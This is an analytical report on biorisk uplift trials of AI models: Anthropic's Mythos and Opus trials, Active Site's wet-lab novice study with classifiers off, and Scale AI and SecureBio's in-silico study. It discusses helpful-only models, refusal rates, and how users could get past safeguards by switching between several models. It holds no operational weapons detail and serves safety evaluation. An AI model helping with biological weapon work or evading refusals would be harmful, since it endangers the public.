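Anthropic responds to this objection in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* It accepts that written trials are imperfect because they leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and an attacker's persistence, but argues that they still make it plausible that AI could help a malicious non-expert more than other sources would. It also suggests that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many people assume, citing its 2024 laboratory pilot, in which even participants who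 had only the internet did surprisingly well.

The pilot was too small and simple to give that argument much support, as Anthropic more or less concedes. It also doesn't add to what is known about safeguards, because Anthropic describes the model only as "a version of Claude". Anthropic is more cautious in the Opus 4 card. The experts it surveyed generally thought tacit knowledge was important, although some thought its importance as a barrier was overstated. The company also admits that it does not know how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model.

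A second objection is that a similarly designed 2023 experiment found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with AI and those written with the internet alone. Anthropic replies that models had become substantially better by mid-2025. This is probably a large part of the explanation, but Anthropic doesn't discuss whether participants in the two trials faced the same safeguards. If only the 2023 participants met refusals, the results would differ even with equally capable models.

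To get better evidence on tacit knowledge, Anthropic co-sponsored a larger laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention. Anthropic did this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

### From novices to biologists with PhDs

For its reported trials with Mythos Preview, Anthropic recruited biologists with PhD-level training but no background in biological weapons or defence. One trial asked them to write a complete protocol for producing a challenging virus that scientists had already described in print. Graders used a 96-point rubric with 18 "critical-failure gates". Failing any one gate meant the whole procedure would fail.

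Counting fatal errors shows how far a plan is from working, although a plan with four fails just as surely as one with seven. The averages in the Opus 4 trial measure something different, since a participant can earn most of the marks on a rubric with a plan that would never work.

Anthropic said it would consider the result notable if people with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, or 10% of the gates. No group came near this:

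- The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3.
- The 10 people with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6.
- The 10 people with Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial with its own control group, averaged 5.6.

If a participant had the same chance of failing each of the 18 gates, and failing one did not affect the others, an average of 4.3 failures would mean a (1 − 4.3/18)^18, or about 0.7%, chance of passing them all. At Anthropic's benchmark of 1.8 failures, the chance would be about 15%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so these percentages only illustrate the scale of the remaining gap.

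The best protocols from the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 groups each had two critical failures. No participant produced a complete protocol, and all but two had at least four critical failures. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview attempt the task five times without a person, as an agent with a wider set of tools. These attempts averaged 4.0 critical failures, with three to five in each. The similar scores suggest that the remaining errors came largely from gaps in the model that the biologists could not fill.

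Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet-only control group, which had only six people. Its discussion doesn't give the control group's average or the statistical test. Without that average, readers can't calculate the uplift from the written results, only the difference between AI groups.

The comparison between models is also uncertain because Anthropic labels the Mythos Preview group "h-only", for helpful-only, but not the Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.5 groups. Those groups may have used helpful-only models too. If they didn't, some of the 2.3-failure gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview could come from refusals rather than ability.

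The conditions also differed. Everyone had 16 hours, but the Opus 4.5 groups could spread them over four days and the later groups over three. Anthropic warns that this kind of difference may have affected the results. The group with Opus 4.6 made one more critical failure on average than the group with the older Opus 4.5. The extra day may have helped, or the Opus 4.5 group may have happened to include better biologists. A gap of one failure between trials can evidently occur without a better model, which makes the gap of 2.3 harder to interpret.

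The choice of participants is also a problem. Anthropic uses this trial as evidence about known biological weapons, a risk category it defines in terms of people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, but the participants knew much more than that. Novices with the same model would probably write worse protocols, but they could gain more from it than the biologists did because they would start from a lower level. The trial can't show which of these matters more.

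### An uplift trial without a control group

In the second Mythos Preview trial, ten biologists from the same kind of background used the model, with web search and extended thinking, to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological scenario. Several outside experts then judged each plan independently.

Anthropic calls this an uplift trial but mentions no group working without the model, so it isn't an uplift trial as this report uses the term. The "uplift" is a grader's opinion of how much the model contributed to a plan, and C is not part of the calculation. Expert graders may judge this well, but they see only the finished plan and have to imagine what the same biologist would have written without the model.

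Anthropic would have considered the result notable if at least one participant had produced a plan that was both substantially uplifted and credibly executable, and if the results had stood out from those of earlier models. No participant produced such a plan, and even the highest-rated plans had technical gaps. In some cases, graders noticed that a participant had proposed an unworkable idea and that the model had elaborated on it without challenging the premise. Overall, they considered the results consistent with those of earlier generations of Claude.

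This failure matters for the choice of configuration because it could look like the effect of a safeguard. A participant who gets a long, agreeable answer built on a bad idea ends up with a bad plan, as might a participant who gets a vague answer from a safeguarded model. The model in this trial had no such safeguards, so its poor advice must reflect its actual limits. With a safeguarded model, the organisers would have struggled to tell whether bad plans came from the model's limits or its safeguards.

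Specialists did better with a helpful-only Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that more than a dozen experts in fields such as virology and weapons defence could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios with it. They rated the model's help from 0 to 4, and the median was 2, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic also notes that experts can find credible routes to a catastrophe without the model, so the feasible scenarios alone are not evidence of uplift. They do suggest that the quality of a plan depended on the user's own judgement.

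### Why Anthropic tests several versions of each model

Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, as it changes during training. To see how the models' dangerous capabilities developed over training, Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 that had been through broad safety training, several helpful-only ones, and the final candidates for release. It found that no snapshot was best at everything. Some did better on weapons-related tests, and others on cybersecurity or working autonomously.

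To be cautious, Anthropic included scores achieved by any snapshot in the report it used for its decision. No single model may have achieved all the highest scores in such a collection. For example, Sonnet 4's 0.635 on the second virology task was the best performance across several snapshots, and Anthropic used a helpful-only version for one portion that the main model refused. The method also tends to overestimate ability, which is the safer error for a company trying to rule out danger. If five equally capable snapshots take a noisy test, the best of the five scores will usually be higher than their true level.

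Human trials lack this protection. A trial takes days of each participant's time, and the company has to begin before training is finished. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic therefore ran its trials on a helpful-only version made from a single earlier snapshot, which it chose using automated tests and its staff's knowledge of how the snapshots differed. The version in the trials differed from the finished model in both age and safety training.

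Testing an earlier snapshot can make a model look safer than it is, and this may have happened with Sonnet 4. Anthropic says the snapshot in the uplift trial was "likely less capable" than the final model, so the reported uplift of 1.70 times may be too low. Anthropic planned further tests but did not expect them to change its decision to release Sonnet 4 under the lighter protections. Given the uncertainty in the Sonnet 4 result, that expectation is the weakest part of the case Anthropic made from the trial.

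A later snapshot is not always more capable than an earlier one. According to thezvi, the evaluation organisation METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released. This was not a biology test.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic was confident that the earlier snapshot had comparable abilities in the areas that matter for risk, because the two versions performed similarly on automated tests. This is reasonable evidence, but Anthropic also reports in the card that Mythos Preview "saturates" many of its most concrete tests, meaning that scores are too high for the tests to separate one model from another. On the two long virology tasks, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and 0.91, yet the people using those two models differed by 2.3 critical failures in the protocol trial. Chance or a difference in safeguards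 could account for some of that gap. But if two models with similar automated scores can produce different results with people, two snapshots with similar scores might also perform differently in a human trial.

### Mythos 5.2 and estimates of time saved

By the time Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2, participants were working in teams on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. In the passages that thezvi quotes, Anthropic reports that graders estimated it would take 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Each scenario had 16 participants, and 13 in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare earths scenario said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

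If 16 hours is two working days, the graders' estimate implies that the model made the work about 7.5 times faster, compared with about 4.2 times for Opus 5.5 if those participants had the same time limit. These ratios are larger than the 2.53 times for Opus 4, but that figure came from comparing two groups' scores, while the later ones rest on what graders and participants believed would have happened without the model. A control group working for 15 days would test that belief but would be expensive.

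Saving time on a plan helps an attacker only if the plan is good. The highest-rated report came from a team of bacteriophage experts, and no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. The graders of the Mythos Preview scenarios had reached a similar conclusion.

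thezvi agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the company's threshold for help with novel weapons, but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have crossed it. He also doubts that the method will detect the model that finally makes a real difference, because each new model is only a little better than the one before.

The Mythos Preview benchmark gives him some support. It required results that stood out from those of earlier models, so a series of small improvements could add up to a large one without any single model meeting that condition. Anthropic had raised the same concern in 2025 about a set of creative-biology questions, warning that gradual changes could hide the crossing of an important threshold. The Opus 4 trial had at least set numerical limits, 2.8 and five times, measured against a control group. Those limits had their own problems, but a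 reader could check the result against them.

Mythos 5.2 is the name of both a model and a product that still has some safeguards, and the quoted passages also don't show whether participants with "Claude Mythos 5.2" had that product or a helpful-only version. Teams complained about particular product interfaces and tools, which might suggest that they used the product, but the Opus 4 participants also worked through Anthropic's ordinary website, with a model whose safeguards had been removed. The 15-day estimate therefore describes either what a vetted customer could do with the product or what someone could do with the model before any safeguards were added.

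## Active Site's laboratory trial with safety classifiers switched off

Anthropic's participants wrote plans, so its trial did not show whether a better plan helps someone who has never worked in a laboratory. In summer 2025 Active Site, a research non-profit then called Panoplia Laboratories, gave novices eight weeks in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports that people with AI models completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than people with only the internet. The models' safety classifiers were switched off, but it is less clear whether the models could still refuse requests, which affects whether the result counts as a pre-mitigation estimate.

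### Eight weeks without a teacher

The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm. Each arm had 39 sessions of four hours. Earlier laboratory studies, such as Anthropic's pilot and one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had at most ten participants.

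The trial had five tasks. Participants started with micropipetting, which means measuring tiny volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were growing human cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Together, these three tasks model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The fifth task was measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

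All participants had four hours of chatbot training before the random assignment, so the training could not favour one arm. The researchers lent out laptops and phones and blocked AI tools for the control arm on the devices and the network. Four people in that arm admitted using AI at least once, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm each came from.

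The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial, so it is evidently the larger laboratory study that Anthropic co-sponsored. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, puts the cost at $1.9 million.

### Few people finished in either arm

The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three, as did five of the 76 people without them.

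| Task | Internet plus AI | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 0.290 |

The clearest sign of uplift was in cell culture, where the AI arm also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%), with a p-value of 0.025. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks, and dropping people with poor attendance can upset the balance that random assignment creates.

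The AI arm also got further through the tasks, even when people did not finish them. The researchers divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI arm completed every step except the last one in molecular cloning.

Because there were so few successes, the researchers combined all five tasks in a Bayesian statistical model. They estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42. Under the model, there was a 95% probability that the true figure lay between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), a range that includes both a modest reduction and a large increase. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, higher than the observed ratio of 0.79 because the model also included tasks where the AI arm had done better. Combining the tasks is a sensible way to handle nine successes, but the researchers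 added this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered.

The upper limit of 2.62 is not comparable with the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as its highest acceptable uplift, because Anthropic was scoring written plans.

The trial was too small given how few participants succeeded. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the core sequence, and about 75 people per arm would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But only 6.6% of the control arm succeeded, and at that rate they calculated a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the completion rate to about 12%. Roughly a quarter of the time, the trial would also have missed a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

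Other people's forecasts were also too high. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before they knew the results. The median forecast was 12% for the control arm and 27% for the AI arm. The virologists, who presumably knew the laboratory work best, were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%.

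### What "no safety classifiers" leaves open

The researchers say twice, in slightly different words, that the models "did not have safety classifiers enabled". They give no other details about the safeguards and do not mention refusal training. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, repeats the statement in a footnote without adding detail. Righetti's post does not describe the configuration.

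Parry and colleagues describe the trial differently, writing that the AI arm had several models, "with some relevant models having their biosecurity safeguards removed". Those safeguards could include refusal training, which would make these helpful-only models. Parry and colleagues also refer only to "some" models, while the trial paper's statement covers every model.

Both descriptions could be accurate if only some of the models normally had classifiers. For example, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than Claude Sonnet 4. If a model had no biological classifier, a statement that its classifier was not enabled would be true, but participants would have been using much the same model as the public.

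The models probably kept their refusal training. Participants could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including some older ones, so the three companies would otherwise have had to supply a helpful-only version of each. The researchers would also have had good reason to mention helpful-only models, because using them would have made the result more persuasive. This is an inference, and a statement from Active Site could show it to be wrong.

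The Frontier Model Forum, which funded the trial, announced it in *Latest from the FMF* on 13 June 2025, 13 days before it began. The Forum described a study of "a leading multimodal AI model", but the trial used models from three companies. It did not explain whether the model would have its safeguards on.

The paper also does not explain how the researchers got access to models without classifiers, such as whether the developers changed settings on the study's accounts or supplied separate versions. Participants could reach the models only during sessions, through a custom homepage on the lent devices. The paper thanks staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for help with "study design and operations", which would fit either arrangement. But in the same sentence it thanks staff at Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, whose models participants did not use.

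The paper also does not report how many times the models refused. The researchers recorded the conversations and counted prompts, uploaded images and the amount of text the models produced, so they could probably still count refusals. OpenAI did this in its GPT-4 trial with a simple word search. A count for each task would show whether the models refused often, even without more information from the developers.

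The set of models also changed during the trial. Participants started with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and several OpenAI models, including o3. GPT-5 became available on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Anyone who finished cell culture in the first month did so without either, but RNA quantification opened only in session 23, so GPT-5 was available for 12 of its 17 sessions. Because the models changed, nobody can attribute the 5.2% to any one of them.

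These gaps will matter more if someone repeats the trial. Active Site wants its result to be a baseline for later trials, and Parry and colleagues have already collected forecasts for repeats in 2026 and 2030. If the AI arm does better next time, part of the improvement could come from a different configuration. Whoever runs the repeat will need to know the 2025 configuration to match it.

### Could refusals explain the small effect?

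The tasks make refusals unlikely. For safety, the researchers used a harmless strain of bacteria, adeno-associated virus (AAV), which cannot replicate by itself, and human cells that had tested negative for pathogens. They also kept the tasks separate, so that participants never carried out one project from start to finish. Any biology student might ask how to keep a common type of cell alive, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests is still supposed to answer such questions.

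Harmless stand-in tasks are therefore useful to organisers who can't get a helpful-only model. If a safeguarded model will answer every question the task raises, H and S should be about the same, and a trial with the public version gives a rough estimate of pre-mitigation uplift. This works only while safeguards are narrow. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5.2 block most biology research tasks, so a trial using it today would probably trigger them even with AAV as the stand-in. Switching the classifiers off matters more for a model like that than it did for many mid-2025 models.

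Active Site notes that AAV is generally considered simpler to build than influenza, so help that is good enough for the harmless stand-in may not be good enough for the dangerous task. A model that willingly explains the stand-in may also refuse to explain the dangerous task. The trial cannot measure either difference.

In their conversations with the models, participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, the task where AI seemed to help most. In molecular cloning, the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. The AI arm submitted its first request for materials sooner than the control arm but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. Safety training can make answers vague, which might have sent some people looking elsewhere, but confident errors in a harmless cloning task look like a lack of ability rather than a refusal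 to help.

Participants' reports also give no sign of frequent refusals. On a standard workload questionnaire, average frustration fell from 5.1 to 4.1 in the AI arm over the eight weeks, and from 5.1 to 4.5 in the control arm. Frequent refusals would probably have made the AI arm more frustrated than the control arm. Participants in the AI arm could also switch between three companies' models at any time, so a refusal from one need not have stopped them. They did become less confident over the eight weeks that the models were useful, but wrong answers would also have that effect.

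One better explanation for the small effect is that laboratory work depends on physical skill, which text does not teach well. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the trial, takes this view and notes that participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Someone learning to handle cells without contaminating them may need to watch it done.

Another possibility is that the participants did not use the models well. The researchers report that 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph of struggling cells is an obvious thing to show a model that can interpret it. That figure is probably a little too high, because the count left out images sent to Claude. But neither heavier users nor people who uploaded more images did significantly better at cell culture. If poor use of the models was the problem, the fault was probably in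 what people asked rather than how much they asked.

Wrong answers and a lack of hands-on skill explain the evidence much better than safeguards do. A count of refusals could still change this conclusion, particularly for virus production, where the subject might have made some models more likely to refuse. But refusals in virus production could not explain the result in molecular cloning, where only about one person in six succeeded in each arm.

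### What a null result with classifiers off can rule out

A trial with fully safeguarded models can find no uplift either because the models cannot help or because the safeguards stop them. In the notation used earlier,

S − C = (H − C) − (H − S)

so a small post-mitigation uplift could conceal a large pre-mitigation uplift and an equally large safeguard effect. Suppose Active Site had got its 5.2% with every safeguard on. A helpful-only model might then have taken 25% of people through the core sequence, with the safeguards removing 20 points of that, and nobody could have told from the completion rates.

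Call the AI arm's score with the classifiers off M, for middle. Then

M − C = (H − C) − (H − M)

and H − M is only the help that the remaining refusal training takes away. For a true H of 25% to hide behind Active Site's result, refusals alone would have to cost people about 20 points on harmless tasks, and the conversations would surely show it. If H − M is close to zero, as the tasks suggest, Active Site's result is close to a pre-mitigation estimate for these models, tasks and people.

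A null result with classifiers off is also evidence about the public versions, because people who gain little from a model without its classifiers would not normally gain more with them on. However, a small gain from the public version does not show what the same people would achieve if the safeguards failed.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in the main outcome runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. An improvement of 6.9 points would have roughly doubled the control arm's completion rate. The trial is therefore good evidence against the 15-point improvement that the median forecaster expected, but weak evidence against a smaller one that might still matter.

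The researchers warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", the phrase Wallace and colleagues used for their tests of what a determined user could get from a model. The limits that they and Righetti describe would remain even if the models refused nothing. Novices may become better at using chatbots, and developers can build specialised biology tools on top of the models. Righetti adds that a trial like this measures both what the model can do and what people manage to get from it, and that outside developers may need months to build the tools that make a new model more useful.

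The researchers made success easier than it would be for an attacker by supplying a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and by simplifying the cloning. This helped both arms, so it has no obvious effect on the difference between them. Both arms also had messaging apps blocked and read-only access to forums, whereas a real attacker with the internet alone could have asked people for help.

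The trial also covers only people who do the laboratory work themselves. *From Protocol to Pipette* raises the case of a novice who uses AI to design an experiment and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. In that case, most of the physical obstacles that held back Active Site's participants would disappear, and a model's ability to produce a correct design would matter much more.

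Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey after the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This cautious response seems reasonable, given that the result was surprising and came from a trial with nine successes.

Righetti does not expect trials like this one to decide individual releases. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it, and this trial took a team of four more than a year. He proposes running one about every six months to check whether the quicker automated tests can be trusted, and letting developers tighten their safeguards if the results are worse than expected. This would work only if the tighter safeguards are effective and the developer can still change them after release, which it cannot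 do once people have downloaded the model. A trial with classifiers off can show when a developer needs them, but testing whether they work requires participants to use a model with its safeguards on.

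## Scale AI and SecureBio's trial with safeguarded models

In 2025, Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models, ran a trial with SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and the University of California, Berkeley. The models apparently kept their safeguards. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) reports that novices with access to several AI models did far better on computer-based ("in silico") biology tasks than novices with only the internet. It also concludes that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use of the models in biology.

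The evidence for the gain is fairly strong, but the evidence about safeguards is much weaker because no group used models without them and few of the tasks were the kind the models would refuse.

### Two cohorts of novices

The trial had two cohorts. The ten people in the non-STEM cohort mostly had backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology. Over two months they answered questions from six of the trial's eight sets of tasks. These included the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers troubleshooting virology experiments, and similar tests on human pathogens and molecular biology. Each person alternated from task to task between having access to the models and having only the internet, so the researchers could compare the same person's results with and without the models. Most questions had a time limit of 90 minutes, and the longest had a limit of six hours.

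The other 47 people had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned them to the AI arm or the control arm, usually for a single task. Three of the tasks were coding problems from a set called ABC-Bench, each with a five-hour limit. The fourth was Long-Form Virology, a difficult design exercise in six parts. It could take 13 hours, including two hours to study a scientific paper the organisers supplied.

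Only ten people answered the 206 questions in the six sets, so the results could depend heavily on who those ten were. Some participants in both cohorts had experience testing language models and writing prompts for them. The researchers describe their participants as ranging up to "expert red teamers", people who probe models for weaknesses. The participants were novices in biology, but some probably knew much more than most people about getting a chatbot to answer.

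People in the AI arm could use several companies' models side by side, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They sent about a third of their messages to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Once an hour, they could also use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report.

### Did the platform have the same safeguards as the public products?

Participants accessed most of the models through a single platform. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether the platform's filters matched those in the companies' own apps, or what system instructions the models received.

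The models almost certainly kept their refusal training. The researchers refer to the models' safeguards, mention no special access, and report refusals when they ran models without human participants. It is less clear whether the safety classifiers were on. A developer can apply classifiers to outside platforms as well as to its own app, but it can also switch them off for trusted testers, as OpenAI later did for SecureBio. Deep Research was probably the ordinary Google product, because the platform did not log it and participants had to export their reports by hand. Participants used Deep Research on 37.5% of the AI arm's tasks.

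"Safeguarded" is therefore the best label for this configuration, but customers using the companies' own apps might have received more or fewer refusals than the participants did.

The trial also shows very little about Anthropic's stricter ASL-3 protections. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under these protections in May 2025, but the model became available only halfway through data collection, and just 11% of participants used it.

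### A large gain, reported as an odds ratio

After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% without the models to over 17% with them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the ratio of the two percentages is only about 3.4. The 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, since the researchers label the interval that way.

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, in the control arm and 0.17/0.83, or about 0.205, in the AI arm. The AI arm's odds are therefore about 3.9 times the control arm's, and an AI-arm accuracy of just under 18% would make the ratio 4.16. If the control arm's accuracy was exactly 5%, the interval corresponds to an accuracy of between about 12% and 27% with the models, so even the low end is more than double the control arm's score.

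The gain varied widely between tasks. In this table, a perfect score is 1:

| Task | AI arm | Control arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.277 | 0.051 | +0.226 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.104 | +0.309 |
| ABC-Bench, "Fragment" coding task | 0.778 | 0.167 | +0.611 |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.534 | 0.582 | −0.048 |

Strict marking partly explains the low scores on the VCT. To get a question right, a participant had to select every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. Random guessing on a list of five statements would succeed about 3% of the time, so the control arm did little better than guessing.

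Novices with the models beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. On the VCT, the experts averaged 0.222 with the internet but no AI. This comparison favors the novices, because they had up to 90 minutes for each VCT question and the experts had only 15 to 30. Answering questions also differs greatly from laboratory work, where *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* found no significant gain in completing the core tasks.

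Long-Form Virology was the only one of the eight sets on which the AI arm did not score higher, and the difference between the arms was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the supplied paper removed most of the advantage of having a model, because everyone already had the key source and mainly had to interpret it. That is plausible, but this was also the task that the models were most likely to refuse.

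### Where the 89.6% comes from

Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting information relevant to misuse despite the safeguards. Scale AI describes nearly 90% as "indicating no meaningful barriers" in its summary of the study. In the body of the paper, the same 89.6% gave "no indication of difficulty", and only this wording matches what the researchers measured.

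After each task, participants wrote at least a paragraph about how it had gone, and a language model applied labels from a list to each response. The label "jailbreak difficulty" was for participants who reported struggling with safety filters, refusals or other guardrails. In the AI arm, 10.4% of participants received this label at least once, and the other 89.6% never did.

The organisers asked participants when they had felt stuck and when a model had been "unhelpful, misleading, or frustrating", but did not ask about safeguards. Someone who had spent an hour trying to get past refusals would probably have mentioned it, so the lack of such complaints is some evidence that serious trouble was uncommon. But participants would also have had nothing to report if their questions were never sensitive, or if one model refused and another answered straight away. Some may have received a deliberately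 cautious answer without recognising it as a safeguard. One person working on Long-Form Virology wrote that a model gave only generic suggestions until the request became more exact. That could have been safety training or an ordinary reply to a vague question.

Participants who reported no problems didn't necessarily get correct help, either. After an ABC-Bench task called "Evasion", one participant who had the models wrote that they hadn't felt particularly stuck, but both arms scored zero on that task.

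The researchers say that these percentages are based on 57 participants, but every percentage they give for the AI arm corresponds to a whole number of people out of 77 (10.4% is eight out of 77). The control arm's percentages fit a total of 68. The researchers may have counted more than once those people who worked on several sets of tasks, but they do not explain this.

Another label, "LLM refusal", went to 24.7% of the AI arm and 22.1% of the control arm, which had no models to refuse requests. It is unclear what the label measured, so it can't be used to estimate how often the models refused.

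The researchers had better evidence available, because their platform tracked every call to the models except those to Deep Research. They could probably have counted the refusals directly, and they could also have looked at what each person did next. Even then, the result might not apply to ordinary novices, because people experienced in testing models would probably find refusals less of an obstacle.

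### How many tasks would a model refuse?

A blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, argues that Long-Form Virology was the only task likely to trigger safeguards, so unsurprisingly few people complained about them. The post has little authority, since its writer drafted it with help from Claude after discussing the study with several chatbots. But readers can check its argument against the study, which mostly supports it.

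Long-Form Virology was one of 210 tasks, counting each question and coding problem separately. About 15 people attempted it, so seven or eight had the models if the researchers split them evenly. There were also eight reports of difficulty with safeguards. The researchers do not break these reports down by task, so the similar numbers may well be a coincidence. But if most of the reports came from Long-Form Virology, then most of the people who attempted the most sensitive task with a model had trouble, and the 89.6% mainly describes people working on other tasks.

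The post probably goes too far in treating Long-Form Virology as the only sensitive task. Zhang and colleagues mention that models also refused on other sets but don't say how often. Some questions about viruses and human pathogens could also have prompted refusals, as could "Evasion", judging by its name.

Even so, refusals were probably uncommon on most of the questions. The researchers also tested models without human participants, and these scored 0.492 on the molecular biology test, compared with 0.253 for novices using models. On LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology questions, the scores were 0.633 and 0.422. A model that refuses a question gets no marks for it, so at least some of the models must have been answering freely. On these two sets, participants lost marks mainly because they didn't use the models well, and safeguards had little effect.

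### Refusals scored as zero, and the option of another model

Refusals clearly did affect scores when models attempted Long-Form Virology by themselves. The researchers ran o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times each on every part. Two of these models, which the researchers do not name, refused most or all of the prompts. Each refusal scored zero, and the researchers acknowledge that this substantially lowered the average.

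That average therefore reflects both the models' ability and how often they refused. Suppose two models refuse everything and the other two each score 0.80. The average is 0.40, so a person who scores 0.53 with help from the two models that answer appears to have outperformed AI, despite scoring lower than either of those models would alone. Scoring a refusal as zero makes sense when the aim is to find out what a safeguarded model will produce on request, but it is misleading as a measure of ability.

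The AI arm beat the average model on Long-Form Virology, at least partly because of the refusals. The organisers also marked the final part differently, using seven criteria for people and ten for models, because they had accidentally left an instruction out of the version people received.

A participant with several models can ask a different one when the first refuses, which a model running alone can't do. If four models each refused half of all requests at random, all four would refuse the same request only one time in 16. Real refusals aren't random, because developers worry about many of the same subjects, but the runs on Long-Form Virology show that models can still differ greatly. If two models refuse nearly everything but two others will answer, the refusals may hinder a user very little.

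Zhang and colleagues gave participants several models partly for this reason, citing earlier work on how attackers could combine models to get past the safeguards on any one of them. But as *Novice Uplift?* points out, they did not report whether participants switched models after a refusal or split a request between models. Many participants consulted more than one model, since 51.9% of the AI arm expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers.

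The score with safeguards on, S, therefore reflects all the models together, so a developer can't treat 4.16 as the uplift from its own product. If its model had refused every sensitive request, the participants might have scored almost as well by using a competitor's.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter misuse better than refusals, which users can easily recognise. They present this as an observation, but no group in the trial used a model that deliberately misled people. Access to several models would weaken this defence. One participant noticed that Claude and Gemini disagreed about a VCT question and looked elsewhere to settle it, and 83.1% of the AI arm checked a model's answer at least once. False answers would also do harm whenever a model mistook a legitimate scientist for an attacker.

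### Did the safeguards "hardly even mitigate" misuse?

The researchers have good evidence that the models still helped novices despite the safeguards. Novices who used these models gained about 12 percentage points overall and 23 on the VCT, and a helpful-only arm would not change those figures. If a lack of this kind of knowledge is a real obstacle to making a biological weapon, the safeguards left novices with a lot of help in overcoming it.

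But the claim that safeguards hardly mitigate misuse depends on how much help they took away, which the trial did not measure. The results are consistent with a helpful-only group scoring either 0.30 or 0.60 on the VCT. Models working alone scored high on some other question sets, which makes it more likely that the safeguards had a small effect on ordinary biology questions.

That doesn't help the researchers' argument much, because developers don't generally intend their safeguards to block ordinary biology questions. Critics can reasonably argue that developers should block more, and the size of the gain on the VCT gives them some support. But to show that safeguards fail at their intended job, a trial needs plenty of requests that they are supposed to stop.

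Long-Form Virology came closest to providing them, and there the AI arm scored slightly lower than the control arm. Effective refusals could have caused this, but so could the supplied paper, or chance in a group of about 15 people. A helpful-only group would have been most valuable on this task, although the researchers would have needed many more participants to learn much from it.

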